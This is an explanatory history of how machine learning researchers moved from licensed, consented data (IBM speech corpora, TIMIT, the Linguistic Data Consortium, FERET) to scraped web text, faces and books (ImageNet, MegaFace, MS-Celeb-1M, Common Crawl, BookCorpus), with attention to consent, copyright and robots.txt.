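# How machine learning researchers came to collect data without asking, and what that suggests about self-regulation

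## How researchers obtained data before the web

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programmers have a program estimate its rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. In the 1980s, researchers got most of their examples from people they had recruited to speak or write, and from texts whose owners had given them a copy. By the early 2020s, the usual sources were web pages, photographs and pirated books, which researchers copied without asking. This report covers how that change came about, whether it was justified, and whether anyone can infer from it if the field would keep to safety limits it set for itself.

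A dataset is a fixed collection of text, images or other records that researchers use to train or test a model, the program that training produces. MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, is also a benchmark, meaning a shared dataset and score that research groups use to compare their systems. The handwriting came from about two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and five hundred high school students. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, the computer scientist Yann LeCun kept a table of MNIST results on a personal website, and in early 1999 its error rates ranged from 12 percent for a simple linear method to 0.7 percent for the best neural network.

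A collection norm is a way of obtaining data that researchers in a field treat as acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. One such norm was once to ask a newspaper for its typesetting tapes and sign for them. Scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites, later became another. A scraping program might, for instance, save every picture a search engine returns for the word "chair". A shadow library is a site that distributes copyrighted books or papers without the owners' permission. OpenAI has acknowledged using one, LibGen, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic destroyed millions of books*.

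### Why text became scarce

The demand for very large datasets began in speech recognition at IBM, which wanted to sell computers. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, his talk on receiving a lifetime achievement award in 2009, Frederick Jelinek recalled that IBM worried computers would one day be powerful enough that customers would stop needing better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power. IBM started a Continuous Speech Recognition group in early 1972, and Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell, took it over at the end of that summer.

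Most other groups at the time relied on stored sound templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem of estimating probabilities. Given a recorded sound $A$, their recogniser looked for the string of words $W$ that maximises

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The left-hand factor is the probability of that sound if the speaker said $W$. The right-hand factor is the probability that anyone would say $W$ in the first place. The group called an estimate of this second probability a "language model", and the term is still in use.

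For the first few years they needed no text at all to get $P(W)$. Their speakers read out sentences from an artificial grammar ("Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol"), and since the researchers had written the grammar themselves, they knew the probability of every sentence exactly. Around 1978 they moved to natural sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and now they had to estimate $P(W)$ from something. They chose to predict each word from the two before it, by counting in a body of real text how often each run of three words (a trigram) occurred:

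$$f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \frac{C(w_1, w_2, w_3)}{C(w_1, w_2)}$$

A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion different trigrams. A text of 100 million words contains at most 100 million of them, or less than a tenth of one percent, even though it would fill more than 150,000 printed pages according to ERCIM's *Computational Linguistics*. Most of the missing trigrams are gibberish, but many are ordinary English, and the recogniser was bound to make a mistake whenever a speaker used a trigram with a count of zero. The group reduced these mistakes by blending the trigram frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words, which are less informative but rarely zero. More text also helped, but little was available in a form that a computer could read.

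Robert Mercer, a physicist who had joined the group in 1972, coined the line "there is no data like more data", which people in the field still quote. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online chapter and not a strong authority, places the remark at Arden House in 1985. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, on a page about the historian Xiaochang Li's research, treats the slogan as the group's mandate from 1972 onwards. The exact date matters less than the order of events, which Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, takes from Li's book on this history. On Li's account, IBM adopted data-intensive methods for commercial reasons before the data to run them existed, and the methods then helped to create the demand for data. IBM's researchers went looking for text they already had a use for, rather than finding a use for text the web had produced. Jelinek's recollection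 about computing power supports Li on this point.

Jelinek's group at IBM used a collection of the company's internal correspondence as training text, and by 1985 it had a system for dictating office letters on an IBM PC, with every parameter estimated from data, according to the abstract *Speech recognition by statistical methods*. In 1987 the group commissioned the University of Lancaster to produce English sentences with the grammatical structure marked. Jelinek says that the group wanted quantity, even if quality suffered somewhat, and that local housewives did the work rather than linguists.

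Their best-known find was Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates, which is published in English and French. It let them try the same mathematics on translation. Christine Mitchell points out in *Whether Something Works* that Canada translated, published and distributed the record every day parliament sat, so IBM was drawing on years of skilled work by government translators. Jelinek explained how the group got it by saying "Luck was with us". Mitchell gives a fuller account in The Walrus. John Cocke, an IBM computer scientist, sat next to someone on a plane, probably a Canadian government employee, and learned that the debates existed in computer-readable form. In the mid-1980s, a tape of about 100 million words arrived at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights. Mitchell found no official record of a request from IBM or of a Canadian government decision to release the data, and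 nobody is sure who sent the tape. IBM's researchers were soon writing of "our Hansard data".

### Shared tests and shared data

A company can train on its own letters without sharing them. Datasets became common property because of a funding problem at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In the 1960s, two blunt assessments, one by the engineer John Pierce and one by a committee he led, had scared American funders away from machine translation and speech recognition. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recount in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that DARPA paid for one round of speech research in the 1970s and then stopped for ten years. When the agency returned to the subject in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne needed protection against researchers who promised more than they could deliver.

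Wayne gave every team the same task, data and scoring rule, and had a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, run the tests. Teams then met to explain what they had tried and how much each change had affected the score, so that everyone could copy what worked. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but according to Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted in *Datasets*, they ended up evaluating themselves every hour.

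The arrangement only works if everybody has the same data, not just the same kind of data. *Datasets* provides good later evidence for this. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and every model they tried did markedly worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. If two laboratories had each collected their own recordings, they could not have told whether one had a better method or an easier test. The makers of a benchmark therefore need the right to distribute copies as well as the right to use it themselves. According to Green's summary, Li adds that statistical systems did well under this regime partly because they were the easiest kind to test. Each round of testing thus favoured the methods that needed the most data.

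TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT and paid for by DARPA's 1986 programme, is the standard example. It holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, who read ten sentences each, and is divided into training and test sets. A first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. Most of the speakers were employees of Texas Instruments. The documentation records their sex, race and dialect region, and shows that 70 percent were men and 578 of the 630 were white. *How to Own a Pool and Like It* (Leonido, 2017) describes one of them, a thirty-year-old with a master's degree who was getting over a cold, whom researchers led to a soundproofed room and told to read in a "natural voice".

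The speakers in TIMIT knew they were being recorded. That is a large part of informed consent, but not quite all of it, because informed consent means agreeing after researchers have explained what they will do with the data. A university linguist who wanted to record students' accents would first have to show the consent form to an ethics board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects (in the United States, an institutional review board). Such a board might have asked how easily an employee could turn down a request from the employer, or whether the speakers understood that strangers would still be analysing their voices decades later. But the speakers could still say no, as could the people who sat for FERET, a face dataset of the 1990s.

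### The Linguistic Data Consortium

Researchers could record speech in booths, but to get hundreds of millions of words of text they had to go to publishers, governments and companies. In February 1989 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's scholarly society, set up a volunteer committee to collect text for everyone. *Text on Tap*, a report that Liberman, the committee's chair, wrote later that year, describes how someone had to find the right person to negotiate with, get permission, and then pester that person until the tapes arrived, often in an undocumented typesetting format. One appendix explains byte by byte how to extract Mark Twain's writing from a typographer's tape. After eight months the committee had several hundred million words, including *Wall Street Journal* articles, abstracts from the Department of Energy and the testimony about the Challenger disaster.

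The terms were an early attempt at a bargain that people are still arguing over. Owners kept their copyright and got no royalties. Anyone who wanted the data had to sign an agreement not to redistribute it or make direct commercial use of it. But the agreement expressly allowed commercial use of material derived from the text, "such as statistical tables or grammar rules". In 1989 a language model consisted mostly of a table of trigram counts, so owners who agreed to these terms were letting companies build products on what they had learned from the text without paying for it. Nine of the committee's sixteen members worked for IBM, AT&T Bell Laboratories, Bellcore or Xerox.

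A permanent institution followed in 1992, when the Linguistic Data Consortium opened at the University of Pennsylvania. By Jelinek's account, it began with a visit he made to DARPA in 1987 to argue that the United States should have something like the national corpus then under way in Britain. DARPA liked the idea. IBM had the money and the interest to house the collection, but Jelinek thought that owners of good material would charge a rich company "immoderate sums". He believed only a university would do, and in 1988 he sounded out colleagues at Pennsylvania. Cieri and colleagues, who work at the consortium, say that Pennsylvania won an open call for proposals. The two accounts are compatible, though Jelinek was recalling his own part in events twenty years earlier.

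The founders of the Linguistic Data Consortium publicly made their case on the grounds of access. Cieri and colleagues quote a 1993 paper which warned that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough data, and that universities and small firms risked being shut out almost entirely. DARPA provided seed funding on the condition that the consortium learn to support itself, which it did through fees. Member organisations pay each year and keep access to everything released in that year, while non-members can license many of the datasets individually. Some datasets have their own agreements, including *CSR-III Text* (Graff, Rosenfeld and Paul, 1995), a collection of newswire text for training speech recognisers. The consortium has raised its standard fee once in thirty years, so after inflation members in 2021 paid 63 percent of what they had paid in 1992. The catalogue now has more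 than 900 datasets. The system was still running in April 2026, when the consortium offered a new speech collection to members who had returned a special licence agreement, and to everyone else for a fee (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2026).

Before the web, researchers who wanted other people's text asked for it, and they built an institution to do the asking. That is weak evidence that they asked on principle. Jelinek's stated reason for preferring a university was the price, since an academic host could get permission more cheaply than a company could, for a collection that companies would use too. Asking was also hard to avoid, because the text sat on tapes in somebody's building and researchers couldn't copy it without that person's help. Hansard is the one case here in which a large text reached researchers without any paperwork, and they used it. One case proves little, and a parliament's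 published debates are about as harmless a text as anyone could pick, but it fits the view that the norm of asking existed largely because the material was hard to get any other way. Oddly, researchers could later license what was presumably the same text, though nobody can be shown to have released it. The catalogue entry for the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Hansard French/English* (1995) lists IBM's laboratory as the source of part of the collection.

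### Reachable, lawful, agreed

Arguments about training data tend to mix up three questions: whether a researcher can get a copy of the material, whether copying it is lawful, and whether the people concerned agreed.

IBM had access to Hansard from the day the tape arrived. Whether it could lawfully copy the text depended on permissions that nobody seems to have written down. The members of parliament had spoken knowing that their words would be published, but there is no sign that anyone sought the agreement of the translators, whose sentence-by-sentence work was the valuable part. The *Tristram Shandy* on Liberman's list is a simpler case because the book is out of copyright, so copying it is lawful, and nobody is left whose agreement could be sought.

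Even when everyone behaves well, a newspaper's permission can make copying lawful, but the reporters and the people they quoted may never hear of it. Liberman's committee also held about five million words of transcribed radiologists' reports, which an employee of Kurzweil AI had donated, and another five million from electronic mailing lists. The committee had dealt with whoever held the files. Liberman's paper mentions no attempt to contact the patients in the reports or the subscribers who had written the messages, and in 1989 few people would have thought to do so.

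Researchers collecting data from the web no longer need the owner's help. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies web pages by the billion without having to ask anyone for a tape. But a page that anyone can open may still be under copyright, and the person who wrote it, or whose face is on it, may have meant it for quite different readers.

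## How photographs of people came to be collected without asking

Face recognition research began much as speech research did, with researchers inviting people into a room. By the late 2010s, researchers were taking millions of pictures from the web, and the people in them usually didn't know. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) traced the change through 133 datasets of still photographs made between 1976 and 2019, which together contain about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. They divided the history into four periods, with breaks at FERET in 1996, the dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007, and Facebook's recognition system DeepFace in 2014.

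| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1995 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2006 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2013 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| 2014–2019 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

These figures are rough. The counts add up to 120 rather than 133, and the survey only covers datasets that are still available online, which is probably part of why the earliest period has so few. A few very large datasets, such as Celeb 500K with its 50 million images, also raise the last average a lot. But without Celeb 500K the average would still be at least 1.5 million, more than thirty times the previous period's average.

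### Photo sessions and visa files

In the first period researchers had to recruit models, hire photographers, fix the lighting and mark facial features by hand. FERET was made in much the same way with government money, which Raji and Fried put at $6.5 million from the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, a team led from George Mason University photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, rebuilding the same set each time. The team often called people back on a different day, because a recogniser has to work even when a face has changed a little. If all the money went on the dataset, it came to about $5,400 per person.

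The reasoning was the same as in DARPA's speech programme. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1999) named a large database of faces and a testing procedure as two of the most critical requirements for reliable systems. The government also began to test commercial products in 2000. *Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) describes the people in the test pictures as "unpaid volunteers who had been briefed on the purpose of their participation". This is close to the textbook definition of informed consent, and the testers also gathered the data anonymously. Raji and Fried found that papers from the first two periods often include statements of this kind. Several datasets were also distributed on physical hard drives, which made copies expensive to pass on.

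Not everyone in these early datasets had agreed to be there. Woodrow Bledsoe, who made the first attempt at computer face recognition in 1964 with money from an undisclosed intelligence agency, worked from a book of mugshots. The government's second round of commercial tests used 121,589 "operational" images of more than 37,000 people, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* by Phillips, Grother and colleagues. Raji and Fried trace these images to a State Department archive of Mexican visa applications. The applicants had supplied their photographs to get visas, not to help ten companies test their software. Later rounds of the same test covered 14.4 million people, about four fifths of everyone in Raji and Fried's survey.

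Even before the web datasets, researchers asked people before photographing them but did not ask before using photographs the state already had.

### Why posed pictures were not enough

Face recognition systems of the early 2000s worked in the studio but often failed outside it. A change in lighting, a turned head or a scarf could prevent a match. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues set out to provide pictures for the harder task of deciding whether two photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions show the same person.

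Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for not staging photographs of people in a laboratory. Varying everything by hand is extremely laborious, and nobody knows how much variation to include, such as what percentage of the subjects should wear sunglasses or have beards, or how many of the backgrounds should contain a basketball court. News photographs already had a natural, though imperfect, mixture of these things (few were taken in very poor light, for example). They therefore decided from the beginning to use only pictures that people had taken for other purposes.

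The photographs came from Tamara Berg and others at Berkeley, who had collected captioned news pictures and used a program to match names to faces. The program got 77 percent of the labels right. Berg's group had not intended the collection as test data, but other researchers kept asking for it and making their own subsets. Huang and colleagues cleaned it up by running a face detector over the pictures, removing false detections and duplicates, and checking names against captions. They ended up with 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Raji and Fried call it the first face dataset from the web, though Huang and colleagues describe an earlier Caltech set of about 10,000 web faces, which researchers used mainly to detect faces rather than identify them.

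The technical argument for using photographs that nobody had posed for research was sound, as later tests confirmed, but it was not an argument for using them without permission. Researchers could have asked people for their old holiday pictures. Some did something similar. Raji and Fried mention datasets of photographs from volunteers whom researchers had persuaded or paid. Asking would have been slow, and it probably didn't seem worth the trouble for Labeled Faces in the Wild, which includes people such as George W. Bush and Madonna. Few researchers would have thought of asking either of them for permission to use a press photograph.

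### ImageNet

Meanwhile, researchers who were interested in objects were collecting pictures of people by accident. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton in 2007, was meant to illustrate most of the 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning. The first public version covered subjects such as mammals, vehicles, furniture and musical instruments, with no branch for people. But pictures of furniture and instruments can also show the people using them. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) quotes the makers of Tiny Images, a similar dataset built from WordNet queries, who reported that 23 percent of their 79 million pictures, or about 18 million, had people in them. ImageNet later added 2,832 categories of people.

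To build ImageNet, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent synonyms for each concept to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so they added the names of broader categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per concept after removing duplicates. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the concept.

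People agreed more easily on "cat" than on "Burmese cat", so the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category and used the results to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. They then collected votes on each remaining image until they were confident enough in its label. In a separate check, 99.7 percent of the labels were correct.

The method has no step for contacting photographers or the people in their photographs. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Li later described using changing internet addresses to get around websites' safeguards against scraping. A publisher could refuse to hand over its tapes, but a script could get past these safeguards.

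Deng and colleagues presented size as a merit in itself. They listed scale first among ImageNet's properties, reported that it had 100 times as many images as the usual small benchmarks, and wrote that such a database "can no longer rely on traditional data collection methods". But according to Hanna and colleagues, senior faculty had advised Li against the project, funders had turned it down, and the dataset attracted little interest until her team started an annual competition around it in 2010.

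The competition changed that. The best error rate in its first two years was 25.8 percent. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4 percent in 2012, about ten points better than the runner-up, and that by 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. AlexNet needed fast processors as well as a large dataset, so its win doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Researchers still concluded that large datasets improve results. By then ImageNet had grown to 14 million images.

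### From celebrities to anyone

Deep learning reached face recognition in 2014, when Facebook trained DeepFace on four million of its users' photographs. DeepFace scored 97.35 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, close to human performance. University researchers had nothing comparable to train on. The largest public face dataset had half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, while Google soon had more than 500 million photographs of over 10 million people. The makers of the next two big datasets complained of this gap, much as the founders of the Linguistic Data Consortium had in 1993. The founders had responded by licensing text and sharing the cost.

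In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) at the University of Washington tested whether a system could pick out one person among a million strangers, as the police had needed to do after the Boston marathon bombing. Systems that scored above 95 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild identified only 35 to 75 percent of faces once the researchers added a million others. This is good evidence that small benchmarks had made the problem look easier than it was.

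The team needed photographs of a million people, more than there are celebrities, so they used a collection of 100 million photographs that Yahoo had released from Flickr, its photo-sharing site. A program took the first photograph with a large enough face from each of half a million Flickr accounts, then the second from each, and so on. If a photograph showed several people, the program took all their faces, since two faces in the same photograph almost certainly belong to different people. The finished dataset had about a million faces, of which 690,572 very probably belonged to different people.

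Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues reasoned that the photographs had Creative Commons licences and so "can be released for research". With a Creative Commons licence, the owner of a work lets anyone copy it on stated conditions, which settles the question of copyright for researchers who meet them. But the owner is normally the photographer, and the people photographed, such as guests at a wedding, have not licensed anything. Prabhu and Birhane quote the Creative Commons organisation's warning that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". Researchers knew from the licence that copying was lawful, and they proceeded as if the people in the pictures had agreed too.

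Microsoft also used the word "celebrity", but defined it broadly. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took the names of real people from Freebase, a public database of facts, ranked them by the number of web documents that mentioned them, and called the top million celebrities. They then released about 10 million images of the top 100,000. The highest-ranked people had more than a million mentions, but over 90 percent of the million had fewer than 30, so even some of the top 100,000 had fewer than 30. According to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020), the dataset included journalists, political activists and privacy researchers, and nobody had told them they were in it.

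The scoring encouraged other teams to find pictures of people whom hardly anyone had written about. Guo and colleagues kept most of the names in their test secret and drew about a quarter of them from the bottom 90 percent of the list, so that competitors would have to cover obscure people as well as famous ones.

### Cameras in a café and on a campus

Some researchers wanted video of ordinary people moving about. Three researchers affiliated with Stanford made the Brainwash dataset using footage from the BrainWash café in San Francisco, where the owners had installed a camera and were streaming the video live on the internet. The researchers used the dataset in a 2015 paper on detecting people in crowded scenes. Their software counted heads and did not identify anyone, and most of the faces are blurry. Still, the customers had no reason to expect that laboratories in several countries would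 study them. At Duke University, researchers made the DukeMTMC dataset by filming students as they walked across campus.

University ethics boards could in principle have stopped some of this, but they mostly had no occasion to. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023), a study of 125 computer vision datasets built from public sources, explains that American boards typically do not require review of research on public data. Many do not count scraping public web pages as research on human subjects. Microsoft and IBM did not have to go through a university's board.

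Stanford's explanation of Brainwash shows how the exemption worked. A spokesperson told The Stanford Daily that the board often requires informed consent, but not when researchers use existing images "from the public domain in this context". The university applied less scrutiny because the researchers had not installed or operated the camera. Duke's researchers needed approval because they made their own recordings. They got it, then broke its terms by making the data public, according to the newspaper's account of Duke's internal investigation.

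As with the visa files, an ethics board looks at what researchers do to people, so it is much less concerned when they download somebody else's recording than when they set up a camera themselves. It makes little difference to the customer in the café who owns the camera. The exemption for existing material makes more sense for a historian reading old newspapers, who would otherwise need permission from everyone mentioned in them, than for a dataset of identifiable faces that anyone can download. Microsoft, Stanford and Duke have since withdrawn the datasets described here.

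### How a complaint about bias led to more scraping

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did up to 30 percent worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They tested the systems on a small set of 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from six countries. IBM concluded that researchers needed better data, though companies could also have drawn other conclusions, including that they should sell fewer of these systems.

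In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) found that in six of eight well-known face datasets, more than 80 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned. Labeled Faces in the Wild was also 77 percent male. To study the problem, they used the same Flickr collection as MegaFace. Their program checked that each link still worked and that the photograph had a Creative Commons licence, downloaded it, looked for faces, and discarded any that were too small or turned too far to the side. For each of the roughly 970,000 remaining faces, they computed ten sets of measurements, such as nose width, facial symmetry and skin colour.

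The IBM researchers wrote that copyright and privacy rules limited where they could take pictures from, and gave the licences as one reason for choosing Flickr. As with MegaFace, though, they considered only the photographer's permission. Scheuerman and colleagues cite interviews in which even some of the photographers were unhappy about how IBM had used their work.

The dataset did not even correct the imbalance. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that they had not selected for variety, so it reflected whatever skew there was among Flickr's users. They offered a way to measure diversity instead, but for age and gender they had to rely on a neural network's guesses, and they warned that the age model was "not likely to be fair". Researchers who stopped dealing with their subjects had lost the easiest way to find out who they were. The makers of TIMIT had known their speakers' sex and race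 because they had met them. Raji and Fried likewise found that a surprising number of the early face datasets, many of them from photo sessions, came with notes on the limits of who was in them.

Other teams responded in similar ways. *FairFace* (2019) started from the same Flickr photographs but adjusted how many it took from each country so that white faces would not dominate. The resulting dataset was smaller and better balanced. Another group thought Labeled Faces in the Wild had too few young people. According to Raji and Fried, the group searched Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager" and added the children it found.

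### Documented steps and inferred causes

The steps by which consent dropped out are fairly well documented, because the researchers who took them described their methods in print:

- Huang and colleagues chose pictures that already existed over pictures they would have had to arrange.
- Deng and colleagues replaced any dealings with the source by search queries and paid labelling.
- Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues relied on the photographer's licence, and IBM later did the same.
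- Guo and colleagues treated people as public figures if enough web pages mentioned them.
- Ethics boards generally left such work alone if the material was already public.

The causes are more a matter of inference. Prabhu and Birhane argue that ImageNet fostered a culture in which researchers saw pictures of real people as free for the taking. ImageNet's prestige may well have spread that attitude, but it can't have been the origin, because Labeled Faces in the Wild came out two years earlier and the government was testing software on visa photographs in 2002. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021) analyses the main texts about ImageNet and identifies the accumulation of ever more data as one of three themes on which the dataset's assumptions rest. This analysis is good evidence of how people justified ImageNet in public, but weaker evidence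 of why a given researcher didn't ask permission.

Raji and Fried argue that models needed more and more data, so researchers turned to the web and paid less attention to consent. This fits the jump in dataset size after 2014 very well, but fits the first move to the web less well. Huang and colleagues collected photographs from the web seven years before deep learning took over face recognition, and their dataset was smaller than FERET. They wanted variety rather than quantity. After they showed that the web could supply variety, others used it for quantity.

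## How crawled pages and self-published novels became training text

Linguists were already copying web pages in 2003, four years before Labeled Faces in the Wild. A web crawl is a scrape that follows links across many sites and stores the pages. Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit, but obeying it is voluntary. When the convention began, owners were worried about their servers rather than about who might reuse their text.

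### A file for turning robots away

*A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Web Robots Pages, 1994) describes early crawlers that swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting. *From ia_archiver to OpenAI* (MacKinnon and Maemura, 2024) recounts that bandwidth was scarce and expensive, so a badly behaved crawler could keep human visitors out.

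Martijn Koster proposed the Robots Exclusion Protocol after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Gary Illyes of Google in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. A mailing list of robot authors agreed on a version on 30 June 1994. Three days later, Koster (1994) wrote in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used it or had promised to.

A site owner puts a plain text file at a fixed address, /robots.txt, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before anything else. Each entry names a crawler on a "User-agent" line, with an asterisk standing for all others, and lists the paths that crawler should avoid on "Disallow" lines. An asterisk followed by "Disallow: /" asks every crawler without its own entry to stay off the whole site. If the file is empty or missing, all crawlers may visit the whole site. Koster and three Google employees turned the convention into a proposed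 internet standard in 2022. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

Robots.txt is a poor way to ask for consent. Only a server's administrator can edit the file, so someone who writes on another person's site has no say. The entries cover crawlers and paths but not purposes, so an owner who welcomes indexing but dislikes training has to know which crawlers are used for each. Crawlers also treat the absence of a rule as permission.

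None of this mattered much while the crawlers belonged to search engines, because most site owners wanted people to find them. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) points out that even social media companies whose terms forbid scraping usually let search engines crawl, often through robots.txt, and that nobody has drawn a clear line between scraping and crawling. A crawler with another purpose could therefore collect pages that owners had left open for Google. Robots.txt probably came to stand in for consent mainly because it was the only statement of an owner's wishes that a program could check on billions of pages. MacKinnon and Maemura object that the file records at most an arrangement between a site owner and a collector, and leaves out the people whose words or lives are on the page. The 1994 document supports their objection, since its purpose was to protect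 servers. Some collectors did not accept even that arrangement, and in 2017 the Internet Archive announced that it intended to ignore robots.txt.

### What linguists said about copyright

In June 2003 a member of Corpora-List, a mailing list for people who compile collections of text (corpora), asked whether it was illegal to store web pages in a private database and show users fewer than 100 characters at a time, and whether every website had to give permission. Adam Kilgarriff, a lexicographer, encouraged the questioner to "take courage! Do it!" He said that getting authors' agreement took huge resources and wasn't feasible, and that the questioner was probably less worth suing than Google. He had heard of people objecting when others took their pictures and audio from the web, but "mercifully" not their text.

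Khalid Choukri, head of the European Language Resources Association, disagreed. The association licensed text much as the Linguistic Data Consortium did. Choukri warned that after a researcher had worked for five years, an owner might come across the publication and demand that the researcher delete the data. Sanderson (2003), in *Legal aspects of compiling corpora*, answered that licensing could not supply enough text for researchers who wanted very large corpora. Sanderson had helped to assemble a ten-gigabyte collection for TREC, a series of tests for search systems, and the organisers had struggled to find owners to negotiate with. Sanderson had the impression that TREC moved to the web for this reason.

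Wynne (2003), who ran the Oxford Text Archive, thought that copying web pages was "technically illegal", but that people who had put a document online for free would probably not mind a researcher using it and were unlikely to sue. Wynne contrasted this with the British National Corpus, for which the copyright holders of every text had given permission. Mark Davies, who compiled a large Spanish corpus, had asked two American copyright professors, who thought trouble unlikely because users would never see a whole paragraph. These people knew that the law was doubtful, and several of them based their reasoning on how likely a lawsuit was. They could also fairly argue that they did little harm, since a linguist looking up a word sees only a few words on either side of it. That argument doesn't automatically apply to a company that trains a commercial product on the whole text.

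Lancaster University's *The web and legal issues* describes several ways corpus builders could deal with copyright by 2012. They could ask each copyright holder for permission, or collect only from sites that allowed reuse. They could also collect without asking and show users only snippets, or publish a list of web addresses so that other researchers could download the pages themselves. The last two options addressed the risk of distributing copies but not the lack of permission.

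The WaCky project built several corpora by crawling the web. For ukWaC, its researchers took moderately common words from the British National Corpus as seeds, limited the crawl to .uk addresses, and gathered two billion words, about twenty times as many as the British National Corpus contains. Anyone who wanted a page removed could write to the project, according to a line at the bottom of its *Corpora* page. This kind of opt-out, in which material is used unless its owner objects, only helps owners who know that the corpus exists.

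### Common Crawl

Each of these groups had to run its own crawler. Gil Elbaz, who had sold an advertising company to Google and then worked there, founded Common Crawl in 2007 so that others would not have to. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) quotes his fear that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Unlike the Linguistic Data Consortium, Common Crawl charges nothing for its data and does not contact the owners of the pages.

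Its crawler, CCBot, gives its name to each server, obeys robots.txt and limits how often it sends requests, according to Common Crawl's description of its infrastructure. It cannot visit everything, so it uses a measure called harmonic centrality to help decide which addresses to visit first. For a site $x$ this is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that many others can reach in a few clicks scores highly, and an obscure one scores low. Each crawl covers about three billion pages. Common Crawl publishes the result on Amazon's servers in three forms: the raw responses, a file of metadata such as links, and the plain text. Language researchers mostly want the text.

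Nobody alters the raw files once they are written, so a site that blocks CCBot today is still in last year's crawl. Removal is possible in principle but slow. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that a rights-holders' organisation asked Common Crawl in July 2024 to remove its members' content, and that in December Common Crawl's lawyer said the removal was about 50 percent complete.

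Common Crawl's terms of use have always been light. When it began distributing data in 2011, it told users "Don't break the law" and gave violating other people's intellectual property or privacy as examples, according to Card's *Financing Common Crawl*. In March 2022 the sociologist Alex Hanna asked on the project's mailing list whether it had a datasheet, a standard document describing a dataset's origin, contents and intended use. Sebastian Nagel replied for Common Crawl that it did not (Hanna's thread, *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, 2022). Nagel listed what the project did to stay within fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. It sampled sites rather than copying them whole, obeyed robots.txt, followed only public links, and did not disguise its crawler. Another member of the list wrote that most or all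 of the data was under copyright and advised anyone training a large model to consult their own lawyers.

So Common Crawl left its users to decide whether their use was lawful, and those users had not done the crawling and could point out that Common Crawl had followed the rules. Stanford took much the same position on the Brainwash café footage. Common Crawl's founders were not trying to supply AI companies, though. Baack found that for most of its history, the majority of its users were researchers from various fields, and that builders of language models became the main group only in recent years. Common Crawl now estimates that it provides 70 to 90 percent of the training text for nearly all large language models. It made that estimate while lobbying the British government on copyright, so it had a reason to stress its own importance.

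### Novels from Smashwords

Web pages are mostly short, and some researchers wanted long stretches of connected prose. In 2015 Yukun Zhu, Ryan Kiros and colleagues at the University of Toronto and MIT were trying to match scenes in films with passages in the books they were based on. They needed a program that could detect whether a line of dialogue and a sentence in a novel meant roughly the same thing, and they needed a lot of fiction to train it. They downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. The resulting dataset, BookCorpus, contained 11,038 books, 74 million sentences and 985 million words.

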